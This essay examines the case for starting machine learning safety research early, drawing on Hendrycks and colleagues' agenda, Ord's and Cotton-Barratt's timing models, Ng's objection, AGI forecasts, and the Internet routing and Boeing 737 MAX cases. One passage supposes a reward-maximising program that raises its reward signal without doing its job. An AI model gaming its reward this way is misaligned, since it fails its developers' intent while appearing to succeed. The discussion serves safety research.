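# Why machine learning safety research should start early, and why companies may underinvest in it

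## The argument for starting early, step by step

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Machine learning safety research aims to make these systems less likely to cause harm, while other research aims to make them more capable. One part of safety research is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Other parts deal with unusual conditions, attackers, and the tools people need to notice when a system has gone wrong. Universities do some of this research, as do frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time.

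Some researchers argue that safety research has to begin years before the systems that will need it, and that companies, left to themselves, will fund too little of it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda by four researchers at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, gives the fullest short statement of that view. It defines safety research broadly, as "ML research aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", but stresses long-term risks and rare events with large consequences. It concentrates on cases where more capable systems would be less safe, or where a problem looks likely to get harder within the decade. This focus matters for timing because there is no hurry to work on a problem that progress in capability would solve anyway.

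### Four premises

The introduction to their agenda breaks down into four claims:

1. Designers settle much of a system's safety early in its development.
2. Safety methods have to survive years of testing, because expert review on its own misses flaws.
3. Hurried work is careless work, so a late start makes accidents likelier.
4. Commercial incentives and regulation will not make up the difference.

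Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that postponing the research raises the likelihood of accidents and that a strong safety research community can bring it down.

All four rest on the claim that engineers cannot simply apply their existing safety practices to machine learning. In an ordinary program, a person can read the instructions and fix the faulty one. A learned system's behaviour comes from a mass of numerical weights that nobody can read in that way, its errors are hard to locate, and it sometimes develops abilities its makers did not plan. The authors point out that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, and they expect software methods to carry over just as badly to machine learning. If they are wrong, much of the case for urgency disappears, because lead time, the time between starting research on a safety problem and having a method that works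 in deployed systems, is short when engineers in another field already have the method.

The evidence given for the claim about design is the example of the early Internet and a report for the US Department of Defense that puts about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in development. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) adds that late safety features cost more and are sometimes impossible to fit, so that developers must deploy without them. Histories of expensive or failed retrofits would support the claim, while it would be weakened if a developer could cheaply add a safeguard to a finished model that worked as well as one built in from the start. The 75% figure describes decisions within the development of one system, but the argument concerns a research field that serves many successive systems. A company that trains a new model every year gets a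 new early stage every year. The claim therefore supports starting the whole field early only if some design choices persist from one model to the next, such as a training method that the entire industry has adopted, and evidence about single products cannot show that they do.

The claim about testing rests on a different sort of evidence. The paper's example is Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which passed peer review and went unchallenged for years before anyone found the flaw. A record of safety methods that experts approved and attackers later broke would support the claim, especially if the breaks came late. Evidence that flaws come to light in proportion to the number of people looking, regardless of how much time passes, would weaken it. In that case a late but large effort could provide as much scrutiny in six months as a small one does in ten years, and only the part of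 testing that has to wait for a new kind of attack or for real users would require an early start.

The paper offers hardly any evidence for its claim about haste. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a maxim of the Roman writer Publilius Syrus, that nothing can be done both hastily and prudently, and draw their conclusion directly from it. The maxim seems fair as a remark about people under deadlines, but applying it here assumes that safety work cannot postpone the deadline. If developers hold a system back until its safety work is complete, a late start makes the release later and costs them money but harms no one. The evidence to look for is therefore whether companies delay a model when its safety tests go badly or release it on schedule.

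The last step in the argument is that rival companies often put low costs and an early launch ahead of the safest product, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Economists' race models, in which developers divide effort between being first and being safe, describe the same competitive pressure mathematically. A related premise is that robust regulation almost always comes after a catastrophe, and even then lobbying or the fear of foreign rivals may obstruct it.

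The paper says that society cannot rely "solely" on incentives and regulation. Few people would dispute that, and by itself it does not show that the shortfall is large. The paper's later discussion of rare events makes a more useful claim. It grants that companies have reasons to make systems partly robust, and says the shortfall is in preparing for events outside anyone's prior experience. Safety spending in general proves little against this version of the claim. The test is whether companies spend money on failures that no customer has met yet. Evidence against the claim would include regulators who act before a disaster, or buyers and insurers who turn down a model because of a danger that is still hypothetical.

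Any one of these claims could be false while the others are true, and the conclusion depends on which one is false. If companies have adequate incentives and the rest of the argument holds, they will start early on their own, and outsiders don't need to do anything. If companies do underinvest but starting late does no harm, someone else should fund the research, but not urgently.

The one real link between the claims is cost. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that early research makes safe systems cheaper to build, which eases the pressure to cut corners. They also argue that it gives regulators ready-made solutions, which lets them set higher but less intrusive standards. Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the argument to crises, when decision-makers use whatever ideas are already available. If they are right, early work keeps some of its value even when every safety law is passed after a disaster,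 because it affects what the law can require.

### Public goods, externalities and free riding

A good deal of the economic case that companies will underinvest in safety, which is separate from the case about competition, depends on the ideas of public goods, free riding and negative externalities. The 2021 paper never uses the terms "public good" or "free riding". It uses "negative externalities" once, in a passage on alignment where Hendrycks and colleagues remark that the economic system would not fully match human values even if corporations absorbed the costs they impose on others.

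An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. For example, someone who burns garden rubbish may get smoke on a neighbour's washing without compensating them. Helbling (2010) observes in *What Are Externalities?* that such effects are often tiny, but become a problem when they are large and prices do not reflect them. If an AI accident injures bystanders, the harm is a negative externality to the extent that the company that caused it does not have to compensate them.

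A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to stop anyone from using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting.

Free riding means benefiting from what others pay for without contributing. Econlib's *Public Goods* gives the example of national defence, which is hard to sell by subscription because an army that protects one household in an area very likely protects the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where people should contribute resources from cases where they should restrain themselves, as with pollution. AI developers could free ride in either way. One might use safety methods that others paid to invent, and another might release a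 risky system while its rivals hold theirs back.

Safety research is only partly a public good. A published method fits the definition well, but a secret one does not, because the company that holds it can stop others from using it, even though their use would not diminish it. And where safety makes a product sell better, the company that pays for the research recovers at least some of the money.

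The economic argument and the argument about competition lead to different predictions about a company with no close rival. If competition is the only reason companies underinvest in safety research, this company has little reason to skimp. But if they underinvest because the benefits go to other people, it will still neglect research that mostly protects strangers.

### When to start, how much to do, who should pay

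Discussions of the subject often conflate these three questions. The claims about design, testing and haste concern only when to start. They don't establish how large the effort should be, since a dozen people can start early, or who should fund it.

How much safety research to do depends on what one more researcher would add to existing work. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rate twelve safety problems for importance (how much risk progress would remove), neglectedness (how little research others are doing) and tractability (how much progress more research would bring). They counted only adversarial robustness, which means making systems withstand deliberate attack, among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Three problems had few papers: using machine learning for cybersecurity, clarifying which values a system should serve, and avoiding unintended consequences.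 They warn that if everyone followed such ratings in the same way, the neglected problems would suddenly be overcrowded.

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a reason to keep going even so. They measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine divides the chance of failure by ten. If the failure is a permanent catastrophe that strikes at random at a constant average rate, each nine also makes the expected wait for it ten times longer. They infer that the value of more reliability does not fall off steeply. Their argument leaves out the cost of each nine, and if each costs far more than the one before it, the returns on spending can still fall.

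Who should pay for safety research depends on why companies underinvest in it. The remedies in the IMF's *Externalities* summary include taxes on harmful side effects, subsidies for beneficial ones, and public money for public goods and basic research. These remedies fit if companies underinvest because the benefits of safety research go to others. They would do less if the cause is a race, because a subsidised company would still have a close rival and may want common rules more than a grant.

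Hendrycks and colleagues close with a comparison to bridge building. Communities do not ask for "safe bridges", they write, just for bridges, and engineers treat safety as part of the design. The question of who should pay for safety hardly comes up, because the builder pays and passes the cost on to the customer. This assumes that builders already know how to make a bridge safe, and safety research is supposed to supply the equivalent knowledge for machine learning.

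### Starting in 2021 and starting in late 2026

In 2021, the advice to "start now" could be taken almost literally, because few people were working on safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found that safety papers made up 0.5% of those accepted in 2020, or about 35 papers. As late as 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, and that Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI laboratories, had no safety research team. Nearly any competent newcomer could therefore contribute something, and there was little need to decide what to leave out.

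By 2025 the share in Silva's count had reached 6.4%, close to 1,300 papers that year. The size of the increase depends on how safety research is defined. Silva counts work on highly capable systems and puts the robustness of narrower models in a separate class, so the total excludes a fair amount of what the 2021 agenda calls safety research. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition and a somewhat different set of conferences, and finds that safety rose from about 9% of papers in 2022 to 12% in 2025. That is a much gentler rise in share, though the number of papers still went from about 600 to more than 2,000. More papers do not necessarily mean more protection. Silva, a critic of the field's priorities, reports that 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics and that only 11% mention harms that affect society directly. Still, by either count, safety research has grown into a field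 from very little in 2020.

That changes what follows from the argument. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post presented as a set of intuitions, says that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes, and that robustness against attackers is still not fully solved. If this is about right, people in late 2026 have to choose what to finish before the next systems arrive and what to leave for later.

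Suppose a new method takes four years to go from first idea to working use, and the next model comes out in one year. Starting on the method today cannot protect that model's users, but it may protect the users of a model released in five years. The same researchers might do more for the next model by finishing a method that is already three-quarters done.

Even in 2021, the case for starting early did not apply to every safety problem. Hendrycks and colleagues gave their lowest tractability rating to two of the three problems they called most neglected, value clarification and unintended consequences. On their scale, this means that a large effort would not be very fruitful yet, either because the concepts were missing or because useful work probably required far more advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika later argued against advancing capabilities in order to study such problems, because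 there was plenty of neglected and tractable work to do in the meantime and the rest of the field would build the stronger systems anyway. The field has since built many stronger systems. The 2021 ratings date from a time when it was news that a language model had learned arithmetic, so anyone who wants to use them to decide what can wait in 2026 would need to redo them.

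## Two Oxford models of when safety work is worth most

When the field of AI safety barely existed, two Oxford researchers tried to work out, in general terms, what to do now and what to leave for later. Toby Ord, a philosopher, wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* for the Global Priorities Project in 2014. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of some disaster just as permanent, and AI was his main example. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) put part of the problem into equations in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*.

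Ord advised patience with technical research, planning around the year by which experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. Cotton-Barratt started from mostly the same considerations but found some reason to hurry by asking what would happen if it arrived well before then.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the less anyone knows about its form, its likelihood and what would help against it. He imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that AI was not the largest risk, or that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the work anyway. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he does blame her for exposing herself needlessly to bad luck. She could have achieved more by doing the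 work later, when the threat was better understood.

Ord also gives reasons to work early. Course setting means checking whether an effort is going in the right direction and correcting it if it isn't, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers education, better organisation and political influence, as long as the gains last and take little effort to maintain. Growth means using labour now to have more later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thinks an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warns that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse.

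The fourth factor, serial depth, bears most directly on research. Some jobs consist of stages that must be done in order, as a skyscraper is built storey by storey. If safety research is like this, extra workers near the deadline add little, and somebody has to begin early. Ord says he is least certain of this factor, and the examples he knew from business ran to a couple of years at most. That is a problem for the 2021 agenda, whose case depends on long lead times, because a two-year sequence of stages is a reason to start two years ahead but not twenty.

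He based his advice on how much each kind of work suffers from nearsightedness. Money, influence and trained people keep their value if the problem turns out differently than expected, whereas a technical result about one kind of machine may not. He wanted the next decade to go mainly to course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more of the specific research in the decades after that. His rough estimates were that specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value, but he offers no calculation for either figure.

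Ord allows for some early research, which can show whether a risk is credible, give the subject academic standing and help with fundraising, but he counts all of these as course setting or growth. A reader who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum thought he undersold it. The reader wrote that concrete research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk. The reader also thought that trying things teaches lessons that planning can't. That is an argument against nearsightedness as a reason to wait, because if people understand a problem better by working on it, waiting alone won't improve their understanding.

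How much nearsightedness matters depends on how far away the threat is. For that, Ord relied on a survey by colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It gave 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and 2050 among highly cited researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. The published version, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), shows how few people replied and how widely their answers varied. Of the 549 people surveyed, 170 replied (Ord's figure is 174), including just 29 from the highly cited group. They were asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 and the standard deviation was 153 years.

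The respondents' median estimate of the year by which there was a 10% chance was 2022. So the survey that Ord took to imply a wait of a quarter of a century also implied roughly a 10% chance that the wait would be at most eight years.

### What one more unit of work is worth

Cotton-Barratt built his model around that possibility. He compared scenario S (for "soon"), in which roughly human-level general AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, or by 2035, with scenario L (for "later"), in which it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. He left out later arrivals because he thought present work would probably matter less in those cases. Many people will have time to prepare for L, but only those already at work can prepare for S.

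The mathematics begins with ignorance about difficulty. Suppose nobody knows whether making AI safe will take ten researcher-years or a million. One way to express this is to treat each order of magnitude as equally likely: the answer is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000. Every tenfold increase in total work then adds the same amount to the chance of success. If *x* is the total work done before the deadline, and *a* and *k* are constants, then across the range where the answer might lie

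P(success) = *a* + *k* ln *x*

The value of one more unit of work is the slope of this curve, *k*/*x*, so marginal returns diminish as work accumulates. A researcher-year added to a total of 100 is worth ten times as much as one added to a total of 1,000.

For either scenario X, Cotton-Barratt then defines:

- *p*(X): the probability that scenario X happens.
- *m*(X): the probability that one extra unit of work on X solves the problem.
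- *v*(X): the expected value of that extra unit.
- *r*(X): the total work, weighted by its relevance, that the problem will receive before the deadline if X is what happens.
- *n*(X): how relevant a unit of work done today is to X, which is Ord's nearsightedness expressed as a number.

An extra unit is only useful if its scenario happens and the unit tips the balance, so *v*(X) = *p*(X) × *m*(X). From the slope of the curve, *m*(X) is proportional to *n*(X)/*r*(X). Dividing the value of early-scenario work by the value of later-scenario work gives

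*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

The constant *k* has dropped out. It depends on how many orders of magnitude the difficulty might span, which Cotton-Barratt argues can't differ much between the two problems. Even if one spanned six orders of magnitude and the other three, the answer would change only by a factor of two.

L is the numerator of the last ratio, so the more work other people will do on the later problem, the less one more unit adds to it, and the better the early problem looks by comparison. A reader of Ord's essay had disputed an informal version of this point, arguing that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves only hard ones for the next person, so the gain and the loss cancel. That is correct within a single scenario, because the formula depends only on the total *x*, not on who did which part. But if AI comes early, there is no later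 work, so there is no loss to cancel the gain.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for numbers to put into the first model. The last row of this table belongs to a second model, in which *h*(X) is the work people have already done on X.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(S)/*p*(L) | Chance of early AI against later AI | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
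| *n*(S)/*n*(L) | Relevance of today's work to each | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| *r*(L)/*r*(S) | Total work each will receive | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| *h*(L)/*h*(S) | Work already done on each | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Extra work on early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as extra work on later AI, even though early AI was only about a fifth as likely.

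These are 23 guesses from one institute, and only the eight about probability were made after a discussion. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first three rows gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. It may be that no one person held either combination, but Cotton-Barratt says that swapping one person's figures for another's might turn a definite preference for early-scenario work into a definite preference for the opposite.

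The assumption of logarithmic returns matters just as much, as he warns in his appendix. If the value of an extra unit of work fell with the square root of total work instead of with the total itself, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the answer would be 1.04, which is almost even. There is no strong reason to think that safety research follows one curve rather than the other. The logarithm suits a problem whose difficulty is completely unknown, so researchers should move away from it once they have learned something about their problems.

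### When work attracts more work

The direct-value model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do tomorrow. This excludes the growth that Ord thought so important, and Cotton-Barratt calls the assumption particularly questionable. His second model takes the opposite extreme, in which total work on each problem grows exponentially, driven by the work and attention the problem has already received. If someone raises the total on a problem by 1% now, it permanently stays 1% higher than it would otherwise have been.

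Under the logarithm, a total that is 1% higher adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is large or small. The date of the deadline therefore stops mattering. What counts is how easy it is to add 1%, and that is easiest where people have done least so far. The formula becomes

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S)

and the medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on the later scenario now comes out about one and a half times as valuable.

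Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so a very good opportunity in one is often better than a typical one in the other. He took the models as weak support for paying more attention to early AI. He ended up close to Ord's view that work aimed at later AI is useful mainly because it brings in more attention and more work.

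He suspected that people would also shy away from early scenarios for a less respectable reason, to avoid embarrassment. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, somebody who spends twenty years preparing for that has a 99% chance of looking foolish, even if the bet was a good one.

The break-even point is the result that holds up best under the uncertainty. If the medians of 1.5 and 10 are roughly right, early AI has to be less than one-fifteenth as likely as later AI for direct work on the later problem to be worth more. In 2015 a well-informed person could believe early AI was that unlikely, but this has become harder to believe. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on surveys by the research group AI Impacts, machine learning researchers asked in 2016 gave 2061 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task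 better and more cheaply than people. By the end of 2024 they gave 2042.

Rerunning the direct-value model with newer odds shows the effect. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), under a demanding definition, will exist before 2100, and even odds that, if it does, it will arrive by 2050. That implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 40% chance of its arriving between 2050 and 2100, a ratio of 1. With the other two medians unchanged from 2015, the model favours early scenarios by a factor of 15 (1 × 1.5 × 10).

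This is only an illustration. Its early window is 24 years, compared with Cotton-Barratt's 20, which favours early scenarios. The factor of 10 also dates from a time when almost nobody had worked on either problem. Past work counts towards both totals, so more of it brings the ratio closer to 1. Even a factor of 3 would still give an answer of 4.5. At these odds, the growth model would also favour early scenarios, unless people have by now done more work on early AI than on later AI, which they may well have.

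The forecasts themselves are weak evidence. AI Impacts also asked when machines could automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, but the 50% date was 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the sample probably included too few people from frontier developers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods, adds that experts on AI have no track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are. Individual forecasters also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

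### Overpopulation on Mars

Some people in the field thought this exercise was premature. The best-known version of this objection comes from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People may be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where he said he did not object to other people starting committees on the subject, so long as he didn't have to join one (Fortune, 2016).

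Ng claimed that the problem was hundreds of years away, perhaps thousands, and that people could do little useful work on it now. The second claim matters more, because a distant problem is still worth some effort if the effort helps. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, Ng set *n*, the relevance of today's work, close to zero. His reason, he told Splinter, was that human-level AI would need algorithms very different from the existing ones. He pointed to translation programs that had read more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Someone might similarly argue that Alan Turing could have done little to prevent hacking in 1945, because he would have focused on physically securing punch cards.

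People who wanted alignment research to begin at once answered that early researchers can look for problems that a whole class of machines would share, without designing safeguards for a machine that nobody can build yet. Some patients with electrodes in the reward centres of their brains will press the button that stimulates them thousands of times an hour and neglect everything else. A program that learns by maximising a reward signal could fail similarly if it found a way to raise the signal without doing the job. Researchers can foresee this without knowing what hardware the program will run on or how clever it will be.

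Even if researchers wait for real systems to test, a weak system may behave well only because it lacks the ability to do anything else. A method that passes every test on weak systems may therefore still fail on a strong one. Some of the questions are also philosophical, and those can take a long time to answer. Philosophers have argued for more than three centuries over Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs every ordinary consideration. They still have no general rule for how a rational agent should treat such offers, and a machine that acts on expected values would need one. If alignment contains many questions like that, its serial depth could be far greater than the two years Ord found in business.

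All this makes a good case that people can identify problems early, but a weaker case that they can solve them early. Turing with his lock might have identified the problem of unauthorised access without solving it. Only the history of particular methods can settle whether early safety methods last when the technology changes.

Another objection to waiting is that anyone who plans to start later needs a sign that it is time. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. According to this argument, there will be no such alarm for advanced AI. Each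 new achievement will be open to dispute, and experts will keep feeling that the goal is decades away until it is very close. In 1901, for example, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903.

The Wright story shows that an expert's "not yet" can be badly wrong, but not how often. AI researchers have also made the opposite mistake. In 1956 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, hoped for significant progress in a single summer on problems that went on to take decades. Events since the argument was made are a better test of it. Researchers certainly still don't agree about the date, and the argument was right about that. But many reacted to warning signs without agreeing on how close the danger was. The AI Impacts respondents brought their forecast date forward by twelve years between 2022 and 2023, the largest jump in the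 series, and safety papers at the main conferences multiplied after 2020. By waiting for those signs, researchers missed the chance to do safety work earlier.

Ng's estimate of "hundreds of years" was far longer than most of his peers would have given. The highly cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2050 for machines that could do most human jobs, though Ng was talking about a different event, machines turning evil.

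### Planning without a date

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, where he argues that people should plan for the whole range of possible arrival dates instead of asking whether AI will come soon or late. Informed people have disagreed about the date for years, and most are individually unsure. Kokotajlo, whom many regard as the leading believer in early AI, considers 2028 the single most likely year for AI to match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27% chance that this will happen by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs past 2050. Ord's own median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

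He argues that this uncertainty doesn't entitle officials to pick the date that suits them, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as though it won't. He also argues against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until the events have begun, and by then only the crudest responses will be left. This is similar to the fire alarm argument, but it doesn't require a theory about how people behave in groups.

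Ord now recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge by giving early AI more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared for it. Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model had supported the same conclusion. But Ord thinks specialists already working on AI risk are hedging strongly, perhaps too strongly, and are probably neglecting projects that take five years or more. For example, if a book needs five years to have an effect, and there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

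His view of direct research has changed somewhat since 2014. He now says that safety and governance are likely to be more neglected today than they will be later, which multiplies the value of direct work done now. In some cases, he says, this matters more than the chance of finishing too late. The 2014 essay is partly consistent with this, since it reserved specific research for the later years, and twelve of the 25 to 35 years have passed.

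His figures also allow a rough estimate of how much value a project loses by starting late. He gives a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2038, so the probability rises by about four percentage points a year in between. For a project due to finish in that period, each year of delay therefore takes about four points off its chance of being in time. That chance falls from 80% to 50% over the same years, so each year of delay loses between 5% and 9% of the project's value. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if the extra knowledge improves the work by more than that.

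In 2014 Ord guessed that specific research would be worth at least ten times more if people did it later. A tenfold gain spread evenly over 25 to 35 years is about 7% to 10% a year. On Ord's numbers, then, the gain from seeing the problem more clearly is nearly the same size as the loss from missing the deadline, and the decision could go either way for an ordinary piece of technical research. It would favour starting now if the work earned a multiplier for neglected work of the kind he describes, or if the project's stages had to follow one another for longer than the couple of years he found in business.

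## What late attention to safety cost the Internet and the Boeing 737 MAX

In Ord's and Cotton-Barratt's models, safety work that starts late may miss its deadline. Hendrycks and colleagues add that late work achieves less, because by then engineers have built the rest of the system around the unsafe choices. Their evidence is the 75% figure and the history of the Internet. They use the Boeing 737 MAX mainly as an example of competitive pressure, but it is also a test of whether late work achieves less, because Boeing had to repair the aircraft after selling it.

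### The 75% figure

The 75% figure comes from *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, a report F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller wrote for the US Department of Defense in 1984. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Frola and Miller "observe" that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in development. They also cite *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a textbook by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Leveson writes more cautiously that Frola and Miller "claim" 70–80%, and she gives no data. She also places the decisions in "early concept development", a much narrower period than early development in general. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) gives 70–90%, but this is a share of all design decisions that affect safety, and the period runs through the choice of architecture.

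In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of System Safety* (1987), US Navy lieutenant Alberta Jones quoted at length from a 1984 study by the Logistics Management Institute that is almost certainly the same report. The quoted passages use case histories as evidence. In one, designers gave the CH-47D helicopter three hooks for carrying loads instead of one. A safety engineer realised that if one hook stuck while the others opened, the crew would probably lose control, so the designers made sure that either all the hooks opened or none did. The study concedes that such successes and failures "aren't logged formally". It also cites NASA's crewed spaceflight programme, whose policy was "no accidents", as proof that the approach works. Jones added a footnote saying that this was true until 28 January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger was lost with its crew.

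The figure therefore probably rests on the judgement of two experienced specialists, not on a count. Even a careful count would require defining a single decision, and three-quarters of the decisions might not account for three-quarters of the danger. A better test would be to trace each hazard in finished equipment back to the decision that caused it. *System safety management lessons learned from the US Army acquisition process* describes a similar audit, though its aim was to draw lessons for managers.

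Leveson argues that late safety work fails because designers learn of problems when they can no longer do much about them, not because they care too little about safety. Safety engineers are often still analysing hazards while the system's designers make the main decisions without them. The analysis then arrives as criticism of a finished design. Starting again is almost never practical, so the designers defend what they have and, if they lose the argument, patch it.

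### Thirty-five years of Internet routing

The Internet consists of many separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol, first published in 1989, to work out where to send traffic. Each network announces which blocks of addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. The original protocol had no way of checking whether a network was entitled to announce those addresses.

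In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally told networks worldwide that it had a route to some of YouTube's addresses. Routers use the route announced for the smallest matching block of addresses, and Pakistan Telecom's block was smaller than YouTube's. For about two hours, much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and did not reach YouTube.

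By 2000, researchers had proposed a version of the Internet's routing protocol with cryptographic checks. In 2011, the registries that allocate Internet addresses began to offer certificates, which let the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement naming the network entitled to announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the statement. Signed statements did not cover half of the routes for IPv4, the older Internet address system, until May 2024, 35 years after the protocol appeared and 13 years after the certificates did. The statements protect only the origin of a route, so a network can still falsely claim a direct connection to the rightful network. A 2017 standard addresses this, but hardly any operators use it.

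Hendrycks and colleagues say that Internet security measures are still incomplete and increasingly complex after decades of patches, and routing fits that description. Getting tens of thousands of independent networks to act was harder than the cryptography. Most had little reason to go first, because signing a route does little good until other networks check signatures, and checking does little good until others sign.

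The designers may have been right not to insist on security in 1989. It would have required a reliable record of who held every address, routers powerful enough to verify signatures, and proof of identity from every new network before it joined. Under the open design, a network could join by making an arrangement with one neighbour. The Internet was also competing with OSI, a family of standards supported by many governments, including that of the United States. OSI lost partly because the Internet's protocols were simpler and already worked, so a more secure Internet might have lost to a less secure competitor.

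The net effect of the open design is therefore hard to estimate. It led to outages, thefts made possible by false routes, and decades of repair work, but it may also have helped the Internet grow, and nobody can measure by how much. The history does show that a fix can exist for a decade or more before most of the people who need it adopt it.

### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its main short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In the summer of 2011, with American Airlines about to place a large order with Airbus, Boeing decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly the new model without expensive simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that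 training.

The 737 MAX had bigger engines than older 737s, and because the 737 sits close to the ground, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This change tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like older 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two such sensors. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

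On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading caused MCAS to push the nose down against the pilots' efforts on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. That crash killed 157 people, bringing the total deaths to 346.

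Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept it grounded for 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion, counting compensation for airlines and the expense of slower production. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though some of that was compensation it already owed to airlines.

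The case only partly supports the claim about early decisions. Boeing decided early to keep the old airframe, which created the handling problem that MCAS was meant to solve. But Boeing made MCAS far more dangerous in 2016, after test flights had begun, when it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Anyone who had checked only the early design would have missed this change.

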